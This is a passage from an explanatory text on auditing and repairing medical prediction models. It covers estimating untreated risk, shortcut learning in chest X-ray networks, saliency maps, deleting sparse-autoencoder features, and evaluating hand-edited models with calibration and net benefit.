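In the invented hospital, 100 of the 1,000 asthmatic patients got ordinary care, and 20 of them died. If the conditions hold, the untreated risk for all 1,000 is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of

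0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100)

or about 12% to 28%. (The earlier range of 13% to 29% comes from a formula that is more accurate for small groups.) The 900 patients who got aggressive care do nothing to narrow this interval.

If doctors left those 100 patients on ordinary care because they looked well, the other 900 were sicker and 20% is too low. Nobody can tell this from the records unless someone wrote down how the patients looked. Without exchangeability, the untreated risk could be anything from 2% to 92%, because anywhere from none to all of the 900 might have died under ordinary care. If aggressive care never killed anyone who would otherwise have survived, the 45 who died despite it would also have died without it. That raises the lower limit to 6.5%, which is the observed risk.

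If all 1,000 asthmatic patients had received aggressive care, no method could recover their untreated risk from these data. Software might still produce an estimate. For example, a logistic regression could be fitted only to patients on ordinary care, none of whom would have asthma. If it gave asthma a weight of zero, it would predict an 11% risk of death for asthmatic patients, the same as the death rate of everyone else.

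Consistency is easy to overlook. The 100 patients may have received ordinary care on a hospital ward, but a triage nurse wants to know what would happen at home. If ward care also saves lives, the 20% estimate is too low for patients at home. Boyer and colleagues warn that treatments in electronic health records often have hidden versions like these. Van Geloven and colleagues add that patients who know a treatment is unavailable may behave differently.

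### Weighting, modeling the outcome, and combining the two

Suppose doctors chose the treatment partly by blood oxygen, which the hospital recorded. The table splits the same 1,000 asthmatic patients into two invented groups.

| Blood oxygen | All patients | On ordinary care | Deaths on ordinary care | Death rate | Chance of ordinary care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 600 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 3.3% |
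| Normal | 400 | 80 | 12 | 15% | 20% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10% |

The overall rate of 20% is now misleading because most patients on ordinary care had normal oxygen, while most asthmatic patients did not.

One method is to model the outcome by fitting a model only to patients on ordinary care. This gives a risk of death of 40% for patients with low oxygen and 15% for the others. The modeler then applies the model to all 1,000 patients, and it predicts 240 deaths among the 600 with low oxygen and 60 among the other 400, or 30% overall.

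Another method weights each patient on ordinary care by 1/(chance of ordinary care), which is 30 for patients with low oxygen and 5 for those with normal oxygen. The 20 patients with low oxygen who received ordinary care then represent all 600 patients with low oxygen. The weighted number of deaths is 8 × 30 + 12 × 5 = 300, which again gives a risk of 30%.

With dozens of features, a modeler has to estimate the risks or the chances of treatment with statistical models, which can be wrong. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, combine the two methods in a "doubly robust" estimate:

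untreated risk = average of [ s(X) + w(X) × (Y − s(X)) ]

Here s(X) is the outcome model's prediction and w(X) is the weight, which is zero for treated patients. Suppose the outcome model ignores oxygen and predicts a 20% risk for everyone. Among patients on ordinary care, it predicts 4 deaths in the low-oxygen group and 16 in the normal-oxygen group, but 8 and 12 occurred. With weights of 30 for low oxygen and 5 for normal oxygen, the correction is 30 × 4 − 5 × 4 = 100 deaths per 1,000 patients, which brings the estimate back to 30%. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors cancel within each group and the estimate is still 30%. If both ignore oxygen, the estimate is 20%.

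Adjustment makes the estimate less precise. The interval around 30% runs from about 17% to 43%, because the estimate for 600 patients depends on what happened to 20. *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* describes handling very large weights by rescaling them or by leaving out patients whose treatment was almost certain. But the estimate no longer applies to the patients left out, who in this example would be the asthmatic patients with low oxygen, the group in the most danger.

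The finished model doesn't need every feature that the adjustment used. If the triage nurse has no oxygen reading, the model should predict 30% for any asthmatic patient. With a reading, it should predict 40% or 15%, depending on the result.

### Treatment that starts after the prediction

Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate a harder case with 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on hemodialysis, they estimate a 43% risk of dying within ten years if transplants continued as usual, and 59–62% if nobody received one.

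To get the second figure, the researchers stopped following each patient at the transplant. This alone would distort the estimate if doctors chose healthier patients for transplants, because the patients left on dialysis would be sicker. So the researchers gave more weight to patients who had remained on dialysis even though their measurements made a transplant likely. They based the weights on measurements repeated every six months because doctors respond to changes in health. In another version, they kept following patients after the transplant, estimated its effect, and then set the transplant to "no" for every prediction.

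Van Geloven and colleagues tried both versions with and without weights, which gave the range of 59–62%. The close agreement doesn't show that the estimates are right, because the weights used only three measurements that change over time: other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium. If transplant patients were healthier in other ways, the estimates are too high. They offer the model as an illustration and say it is not meant for clinical use.

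### Two tests on real records

Coston and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. They had more than 30,000 calls with over 1,000 features each. To predict whether a child would be reported again within six months, they trained an ordinary model on all the calls and a counterfactual model only on those that staff had not investigated.

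The ordinary model looked better on the usual test, which compares predictions with recorded outcomes. The doubly robust test favored the counterfactual model and showed that the ordinary one underestimated risk, especially for families whom an investigation had helped. The researchers also ran both tests on simulated data, where they knew every outcome with and without treatment. There the usual test picked the wrong model, and the doubly robust test came closest to the truth.

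They also looked at children whom social workers later placed outside the home. If staff investigated only the half of calls that the ordinary model ranked riskiest, they would miss nearly half of these children, compared with 27% using the counterfactual model. This supports the counterfactual model, but social workers decide on placement, so the comparison partly measures agreement with them. The estimates also rely on an assumption nobody can test, that the records include everything that influenced both the hotline staff's decisions and the risk.

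Boyer and colleagues estimated the ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke or coronary death without statins. They used data on 4,149 US adults who had not used statins, 288 of whom had one of these events. They fitted two logistic regressions with the same features. The first ignored whether people started statins, while the second stopped following people once they started statins and weighted those who remained. The table compares the models on held-out people, first against the recorded outcomes and then with a doubly robust adjustment. Squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

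| Measure | Ordinary model | Weighted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error, recorded outcomes | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Squared error, adjusted to no statins | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| AUC, recorded outcomes | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| AUC, adjusted to no statins | 0.740 | 0.751 |

The ranking reverses as theory predicts, and the ordinary model generally underestimated risk without statins. But the differences are small compared with their uncertainty. Three adjustment methods also gave noticeably different answers, which Boyer and colleagues take as a sign that at least one of the underlying models was wrong.

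*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) uses doubly robust estimates to search for groups of patients whose untreated risk a model gets wrong. The search doesn't need the groups to be named in advance, so it could find an asthma problem that no one suspected, provided the records include the treatment.

### Borrowing the treatment's effect from trials

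A randomized trial can sometimes provide an estimate when the records can't. Suppose all 1,000 asthmatic patients got aggressive care and 5% died. If a trial showed that this care divides the odds of death by 4.75, the patients' risk without it would be 20%. The calculation works only if the trial tested the same care on similar patients.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to the records of 4 million people in British primary care to predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease with and without blood pressure drugs. The table shows the results for a hypothetical 65-year-old woman with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140.

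| Model | Risk with the drugs | Risk without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | 17.68% | 15.32% |
| Drug effect fixed at the trial value | 12.79% | 17.25% |
| The same model three months later, after treatment lowers her blood pressure to 120 | 11.05% | 14.96% |
| Trial value, always using her blood pressure from before treatment | 13.01% | 17.54% |

In the ordinary model, the drugs appear to raise the patient's risk, probably because doctors prescribe them to people already in danger. Holding the drugs' effect at the trial value while fitting the other terms corrects its direction. This is like redrawing a term, except that the other terms can adjust to the new value.

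The third row shows a new error. Her predicted risk on the drugs falls from 12.79% to 11.05%, although the first prediction already assumed she would take them. The model counts the benefit twice, once through the drugs' own effect and again through her lower blood pressure. Using her blood pressure from before treatment fixes this, if her doctor still has the reading.

The researchers also tried to check one of their models by weighting the records instead of relying on the trials. A small fraction of people carried most of the weight, and the drugs' estimated effects were in the wrong direction, so even a dataset of 4 million people can fail to meet the conditions for estimating untreated risk. Sperrin and colleagues suspect that unmeasured reasons for treatment distorted the estimates.

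The main test of the trial-based models was partly circular, because the researchers used the same trial effects to estimate how people would have fared without the drugs. The test shows that the models fit the records well, assuming those effects are right for these patients.

### Outcomes that earlier decisions hide

The records in earlier examples contained an outcome for every patient, even if treatment changed it. Sometimes a decision also determines whether anyone learns the outcome. In *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied about 425,000 emergency department visits in the MIMIC-IV records. Doctors first decide whether to admit a patient to the hospital and then whether to use intensive care. The data include deaths in the hospital but not deaths among patients sent home.

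A model trained only on admitted patients could be wrong about those sent home, because doctors also act on things that nobody records, such as slurred speech. If two patients have the same recorded features and the doctor admits only one, the other probably looked healthier. Sadhuka and colleagues use this information by modeling decisions and deaths together:

1. A logistic formula turns the recorded features into an average risk of death.
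2. The doctor's own estimate for the patient varies randomly around that average, to represent what the doctor sees but does not record.
3. The doctor sends the patient home if the estimate is below one threshold, to intensive care if it is above a higher one, and to an ordinary ward otherwise.
4. If the doctor admits the patient, the patient dies with a probability equal to the latest estimate.

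The software then searches for formulas and thresholds that fit both the decisions and the recorded deaths. In simulations that followed these rules, the model's AUC for patients with hidden outcomes was 0.786, compared with 0.743 for the best alternative, and its probabilities were much better calibrated. In the real data, the researchers could check the model's death predictions only for admitted patients, so its accuracy for those sent home is unknown.

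The estimated risk threshold for intensive care was 5.1% for women and 4.5% for men. Sadhuka and colleagues stress that the gap is small and that the model does not explain it.

Step 4 assumes that admission has no effect on the risk of death, which matters for the asthma problem. If intensive care lowered the death rate of asthmatic patients to 5%, this model would treat 5% as their risk. The model could also produce different thresholds for men and women just because intensive care worked better for men. The method therefore addresses hidden outcomes, but not outcomes that treatment has changed.

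### When to estimate and when to edit

Estimating untreated risk is better than editing the model's terms when the records show who received the treatment, when, and why, and include enough untreated patients of each kind. It can correct every term at once, including distortions no auditor noticed, whereas an editor changes only the terms that look wrong. It also compares treated and untreated patients directly, so the size of the correction doesn't depend on someone's judgment.

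An EBM fitted to untreated patients, with weights if necessary, is still readable, and an auditor should check its graphs the same way as any other EBM's.

None of this work is necessary when the prediction doesn't guide treatment, as with the insurer's forecast. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, say it is an overstatement to claim that any prediction model without a causal basis may be futile or harmful.

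Editing the model is the only option when the records omit the treatment, when every patient of a certain kind received it and no trial measured its effect, or when a hospital has bought a finished model without its data. The records behind the 2015 pneumonia model cover only hospital patients and omit their treatments, so they can't show how anyone would have fared at home. The smaller Pittsburgh dataset included outpatients, so it could support an estimate for the kinds of patients doctors sometimes treated at home. For asthmatic patients whom doctors always admitted, a new asthma score would have to come from other records or from clinical judgment.

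## Inspecting neural networks for the same faults

An auditor can see the whole of an EBM by reading all its graphs, but a neural network has no graph for asthma. It spreads the effect of asthma over thousands or millions of weights, which also encode the effects of other features, and the effect can differ from patient to patient. This is why the Pittsburgh team set its network aside in the 1990s.

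In an image network, even the inputs have no useful names, because they are individual pixels. Nobody can say beforehand how a single pixel in a chest X-ray should change the prediction, so auditors test the network from outside or look inside it for patterns that people can recognize.

### Networks that recognized the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The table shows how well a neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images performed on held-out images from those two hospitals and on images from Indiana.

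| Test images | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined AUC is higher than the AUC for either hospital because it mostly compares Mount Sinai patients who have pneumonia with NIH patients who don't. A network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

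The researchers then trained networks on sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the held-out images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise.

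Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians use to label left and right made this easier, but covering them would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Training on images from a single hospital isn't a reliable solution either. At Mount Sinai, a network told inpatient from emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

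An extreme version of this problem appeared early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, taken from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain. They report that networks reached AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset.

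To see what the networks relied on, the researchers altered images. In one negative X-ray, they replaced the left/right marker with one from a positive X-ray. This raised the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 from −13.86 to −0.01, which is a rise in probability from about one in a million to about 50%. Fewer than 1% of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. They also trained a separate system to make negative images look positive. It changed the lungs as well as the markers, so networks can learn real signs of the disease alongside shortcuts.

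### What a test at another hospital can miss

Testing a network at another hospital can expose a shortcut that depends on local markers, but not one that works equally well at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognize a patient's sex at a new hospital. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both hospitals, a detector could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test.

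Treatment can cause the same problem. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. A network that mainly detects drains could do well at every hospital that uses them. But Zech and colleagues warn that it might miss emergency department patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain yet.

The asthma pattern could pass in the same way if doctors at the second hospital also gave most asthmatic patients aggressive care. An auditor should therefore look for a test hospital that treats these patients differently.

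An auditor who checks only the AUC can also miss a serious failure. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. One network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, and it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were more reliable. (The two comparisons cover different sets of findings.) But with the decision thresholds chosen at NIH, this network detected only 0.8% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford, down from 42.4% at NIH, though it still ranked patients for edema with an AUC of 0.83.

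Models can perform well on external data. The COVID-19 detector in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) had an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from its own source and 0.79–0.82 on three external datasets. These scores are far below 0.99, but they barely changed between hospitals.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one kind of shortcut. These networks found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method can find only the kinds of shortcut that someone has thought to look for.

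### Comparing groups of patients

An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut can compare the network's performance on inputs with and without it. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with chest drains but 0.770 on images without them. The paper also reports a similar comparison for a simple classifier trained on the internal output of MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and reports. The classifier's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

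The drain labels were poor, so the small gap is weak evidence that the newer model relies less on drains. Another network had labeled the images without a collapsed lung, and it marked a drain in 46% of them, which seems high. The researchers examined five images by eye and found a drain in three that were labeled as having none. In another of their datasets, one group had only four positive test images, too few for a useful comparison.

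Another approach is to edit an image, so that both versions being compared come from the same patient. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a system that modifies real chest X-rays. Its results suggest that current models trained to detect several diseases at once may use shortcuts, such as treating one disease as a sign of another.

Even perfect group labels may not reveal an effect of treatment, because the test compares predictions with recorded outcomes, which already reflect the treatment. To find the asthma problem, the auditor would also have to split the asthmatic patients by the care they received.

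### Maps of what influenced a prediction

Attribution methods divide one prediction among its inputs. For images, the result is often a heat map called a saliency map. DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, which gradually changes a reference image into the image of interest and adds up how much each pixel's change moves the output. It then averages the results over many reference images.

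For a logistic regression, the same method gives each feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. For an asthmatic patient in the invented hospital, that is −0.58 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.52, the same as the centered asthma term. In a network the number can differ for every patient, so an auditor has to look at many patients. Joseph Janizek, who worked on the COVID-19 study, said in an interview with the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that a handful of X-rays can make a faulty system appear to behave well.

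A map shows which parts of an image the network relied on, but not what it detected there. A bright area over the lung could mean pneumonia or a chest drain. Differences in sharpness can affect the whole image, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks can also use cues that people can't easily see.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps can at least indicate which individual predictions are wrong. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and checked whether correct positive findings scored higher than false alarms. The table shows the AUCs for one network. Confidence is the prediction's distance from the decision threshold.

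| Hospital | Map concentrated on the chest | Network's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps barely improved a combined error detector calibrated at NIH. In Hanoi they made it worse, because their relationship to errors had reversed. Two other attribution methods showed a similar change between hospitals.

The way this network makes predictions helps explain the result. Its last step averages the evidence for a disease over a 10-by-10 grid of locations and adds a constant:

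score = constant + (1/100) × (sum of the evidence at all locations)

The map shows this same evidence before averaging, with negative values set to zero, so it isn't an independent check on the score. A confident false alarm also requires strong evidence, usually somewhere in the chest. Drains are in the chest too, so a network that relied on them could produce maps that look reasonable.

The study tested whether maps can flag individual errors, so it does not show that they are useless for auditing. DeGrave and colleagues instead looked for patterns across many images, then confirmed those patterns by altering the images.

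### Training a readable model to imitate the network

An auditor can also train an EBM to predict the network's output instead of the recorded outcomes. If z is the network's log-odds for a patient, the EBM's curves should make this sum over all patients as small as possible:

Σ (z − β₀ − f₁(x₁) − … − fₙ(xₙ))²

The EBM's graphs then show approximately how the network uses each feature. The method requires no recorded outcomes, so a hospital can use it on a model it has bought.

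The imitation can miss a fault that its curves cannot represent. Suppose a network lowers the log-odds by 1 for asthmatic patients under 65 and raises them by 1 for those 65 and over. If the two groups are the same size and asthma is unrelated to age, the imitation's asthma graph will be flat, and the imitation will miss the fault unless the auditor adds a pairwise term for asthma and age.

The imitation can also miss a fault that affects few patients. If 1% of patients have a condition that lowers the log-odds by 1, and the standard deviation of the network's log-odds is 1.2, the condition accounts for about 0.7% of their variance. An imitation that reproduces 99% of the variance could leave out the condition's effect. When features are correlated, the imitation might also attribute the effect of asthma to inhalers.

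Imitating an image model is harder because pixels make poor features. The LIME method divides one image into patches, hides different combinations of them, and fits a linear model to the changes in the network's prediction, so its explanation applies only to that image. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, LIME often gave different results from the other attribution methods for how much one of the networks focused on the chest.

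### Deleting features inside a language model

To delete something from a network, an auditor first has to find a part with a recognizable meaning. Single units rarely have one. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the list of numbers at one point in the model. Each v is the direction that represents a feature, and each f is that feature's strength, which is usually zero. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to capture, which was between 1% and 15% of the variance in this study.

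The researchers used a small language model, Pythia-70M, to classify short biographies as those of professors or nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. Held-out biographies from the same source could not have shown whether the classifier relied on profession or gender. The repair had four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features that matter most. This left 67.
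2. Read the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and decide whether the feature is relevant to profession. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote language associated with women.
3. Set those 55 features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

The resulting classifier was tested on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often its answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means it no longer relied on gender.

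| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Deleted, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Deletion followed by further training was as accurate overall as training on balanced data, but about three percentage points less accurate for the worst group. Its main advantage is that it needed no labeled biographies of male nurses or female professors. If a modeler has such data, training on it is simpler and gave slightly better results here. Further training on the biased data could have brought the gender effect back through other features, as inhalers did for asthma, but in this case it didn't.

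This was one task with a small model, and gender was irrelevant to the task. Asthma is relevant to the risk of death, so deleting it inside a network would still leave the predicted risk for asthmatic patients too low, as deleting it from an additive model would.

The features may also be less reliable than they look. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that people find them far easier to interpret than a network's raw activity. But *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that a feature with an apparently clear meaning can fail to respond where it obviously should, because a more specific feature responds instead. Deleting a feature for "female" words could therefore leave part of the gender signal in place.

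Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one large example, the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features, so two auditors of the same model could judge quite different lists of features. Marks and colleagues' result holds despite these problems because they measured it on balanced data. Without a test like that, an auditor wouldn't know how much of the unwanted signal remained.

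### Unequal costs of removing a feature

Removing a misleading feature can also make predictions worse for some groups, even if the removal works as intended. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* proves this for linear models with enough weights to fit their training data in many ways. It can happen even in balanced data, where each label occurs equally often with each value of the feature.

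An invented example shows why. A model predicts a severity score from three findings, A, B and C, each of which should add 4 points. The records also contain an irrelevant number s, which is 1 for patients with A, 2 for patients with B and −1 for patients with C. Every patient in the training data has only finding A, so any weights on A and s that add up to 4 fit perfectly. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is 2 and 2. B and C get a weight of zero because they never occur in training. If the modeler removes s and retrains, A's weight becomes 4.

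| Patients | Correct score | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Finding B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Finding C | 4 | −2 | 0 |

Removing s helps patients with C but harms those with B, for whom s happened to make up for what the model hadn't learned. If twice as many patients had B as C, the average squared error across the two groups would rise from 12 to 16. The paper reports that its results also hold for nonlinear models in experiments on toxic online comments and photographs of celebrities.

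The paper proposes robust self-training to remove the feature without lowering overall accuracy. The original model labels additional examples, and a new model learns from them without access to the feature. For the asthma problem, this could repeat the fault, because the original model would label asthmatic patients as low-risk and the new model could learn to associate that label with inhalers.

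## Judging whether a repaired model is fit for use

Whoever has to approve a repaired model for hospital use will probably ask what the repair did to held-out accuracy. If the repair removed an effect of past treatment, accuracy should fall, because the held-out records also contain that effect. But a mistaken edit lowers accuracy too, so the fall doesn't show whether the repair was good.

### Why overall scores barely react

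An edit can change overall accuracy only through the patients it affects. When Wang and colleagues edited the pneumonia model's age curve above 100, the edit affected 28 of 5,000 patients, so even 28 new errors would have lowered overall accuracy by only 0.56 percentage points. It caused two, which lowered accuracy among those 28 patients by 7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that scores calculated across all patients are not very sensitive to such edits, and they consider accuracy less important than how a model performs in its intended use.

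A rise in the score can mislead too. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (2022), Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues trained an EBM to predict which patients would die or return to intensive care within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected its 85 terms in four hours and removed 18. The AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680, which the researchers took as a sign that the model would work better on new patients. But the model had already reached 0.681 with its 80 single-feature terms, before the researchers added the five pairwise terms that the team later removed. Removing the other 13 terms made almost no difference to the AUC, so it can't be used to judge whether the team was right to remove them.

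### What to measure instead

The editor can list every patient whose prediction the repair changes and count how many cross the decision threshold in each direction. A doctor can then read those patients' records, or a random sample of them if the list is long.

The next step is to find out who these patients are. The editing program GAM Changer sorts the features by how much these patients differ from all patients, using this distance:

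distance = √( Σ (share among affected patients − share among all patients)² )

The sum runs over the feature's bins. If women make up 50% of all patients but 75% of the affected ones, the distance is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. An approver can then ask for the error rates in the groups at the top of the list. With only a few dozen affected patients, though, some large distances will be due to chance.

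Calibration is informative when some patients did not receive the treatment. The table compares each model's predictions with the 20 deaths among the invented hospital's 100 asthmatic patients who received ordinary care.

| Model | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Observed ÷ predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 6.5 | 20 | 3.1 |
| Asthma term deleted | 10.45 | 20 | 1.9 |
| Asthma score redrawn | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |

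The last row looks perfect only because the new score came from the same 100 patients, so a fair test needs different patients. If doctors chose ordinary care for healthier patients, the comparison also needs weights. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) describes how to do this across the whole range of risk, by dividing patients into equal-sized groups according to predicted risk and comparing each group's average prediction with its weighted outcome rate. Boyer and colleagues prove that the conditions for fitting a model of untreated risk also suffice for estimating its calibration curve. Those conditions often fail, as they did in the British primary care records that Sperrin and colleagues used.

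### Weighing false alarms against missed cases

A model can rank patients well and be well calibrated without improving any decision. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that these two qualities alone should not justify using a model, because neither accounts for the harm mistakes cause. Their example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the probability is at least 10%, accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumor. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% (19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two).

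Net benefit puts this trade-off into a single number:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / n

Here t is the decision threshold and n is the number of patients. At a threshold of 10%, each false positive subtracts one-ninth as much as each true positive adds. The table applies the formula to the invented hospital's 10,000 patients. A true positive is a patient the hospital admits who would otherwise die. The repaired model is the one with the redrawn asthma score.

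| | Original model | Repaired model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients admitted | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Net benefit per 10,000 patients, from recorded deaths | 100 | 61 |
| Net benefit per 10,000 patients, from deaths under ordinary care | 100 | 211 |

Net benefit calculated from recorded deaths is higher for the unrepaired model, just as accuracy is. To show the repaired model's advantage, someone would have to estimate what would have happened to patients under ordinary care.

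People also disagree about the threshold, so Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds and looking for a model with the highest net benefit across that range. According to the review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, such plots are uncommon for machine-learning models in cardiac surgery, and there is no evidence that using most of the published models would improve decisions.

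### The case against editing by hand

Once a team accepts that good repairs lower accuracy, it can also excuse a bad edit that lowers accuracy. Testing on held-out data normally protects against a modeler's wishful thinking, but hand editing weakens that protection. An edited curve may also have no data to support it, and the person who drew it may have a stake in the result.

Data scientists raised similar concerns when Wang and colleagues asked seven of them to try GAM Changer. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media, and all had built additive models at work. Each spent about an hour thinking aloud while editing a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. All seven gave the tool the highest rating for enjoyment, but the researchers had recruited them through the message board of a GAM software library, so they were probably more interested in editing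 than most data scientists. The study tested whether the tool was easy to use and met the participants' needs, not whether their edits improved the model.

One participant thought it was more "objective" to retrain a model until it learned the expected patterns. Every curve would still come from the data. Another participant warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want" and said that editors must be able to justify their changes.

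The participants also disagreed over a curve for a borrower's debt-to-income ratio. The predicted chance of repayment rose as the ratio went from 0% to 3%, stayed level until 8%, and then fell. One suggested task was to raise the score for the lowest ratios. Five participants said the original shape made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one was uncomfortable changing it without asking finance experts, and another kept the trend but smoothed out small bumps.

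The two people who raised the score gave different reasons. One said that other features, such as the number of open accounts, would reflect inexperience. This is a factual claim, and the model's curve is some evidence against it because the curve already adjusts for the other features. The second person did not want to punish people for having no debt. Data cannot settle whether that is right, so an approver has to decide whether the lender should make that choice and who has the authority to make it.

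Retraining doesn't avoid human judgment either. The participant who preferred it trained several models with different settings and kept those that were accurate and showed the expected trends. Someone still had to decide which trends to expect. The rejected models may also leave no trace, whereas GAM Changer logs every edit and can reverse it. The participant who warned about arbitrary edits particularly liked this log because auditors could use it to review the model. But it records only what an editor did and their stated reason, which may be wrong. Wang and colleagues concede that users could still overfit a model, introduce harmful bias or maliciously manipulate predictions despite these safeguards. They call for guidelines on editing and research on how to audit it.

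Lending rules require companies to explain their decisions to applicants, and two participants said they had to fix counterintuitive curves for this reason. At one company, the legal compliance team decides which features to keep after looking at how the model behaves. These firms would change their models even without an editing tool, so a visible record of the changes is an improvement. However, the rules also create a risk that firms will remove a true pattern because it is hard to explain to a customer.

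### Deleting a true surprise

An expert can remove a real discovery from a model because it looks like a mistake. For example, the clinicians who underestimated the danger of high blood urea nitrogen would have made a model worse by editing it to match their expectations.

The readmission team tried to limit this risk by agreeing in advance to look for terms that reproduced unfair differences in care, contained an artifact of how the data arose, contradicted medical knowledge, or were impossible to interpret. They found at least one of these problems in 33 of the 85 terms, but removed only the 18 where the problem was clear and would affect many patients. Hegselmann and colleagues found it hard to decide which terms met this standard and expected that other reviewers would often disagree with them. Requiring that a problem affect many patients is also risky, since a dangerous term for a rare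 condition could stay in the model.

The team had the strongest grounds for removing five terms for a blood-clotting test. The histograms showed that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019, so the patterns learned from older results no longer applied. However, the team most often removed a term because nobody could interpret it, which is not evidence that the pattern is false. Team members also noticed that they tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence.

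An approver could therefore ask the team to name a cause for each deletion, such as the changed test, and to investigate any term that is merely surprising. When nobody knows the cause, the team can leave the term out temporarily and list it as a finding to check against records from hospitals with different practices.

### When a harmful model looks accurate

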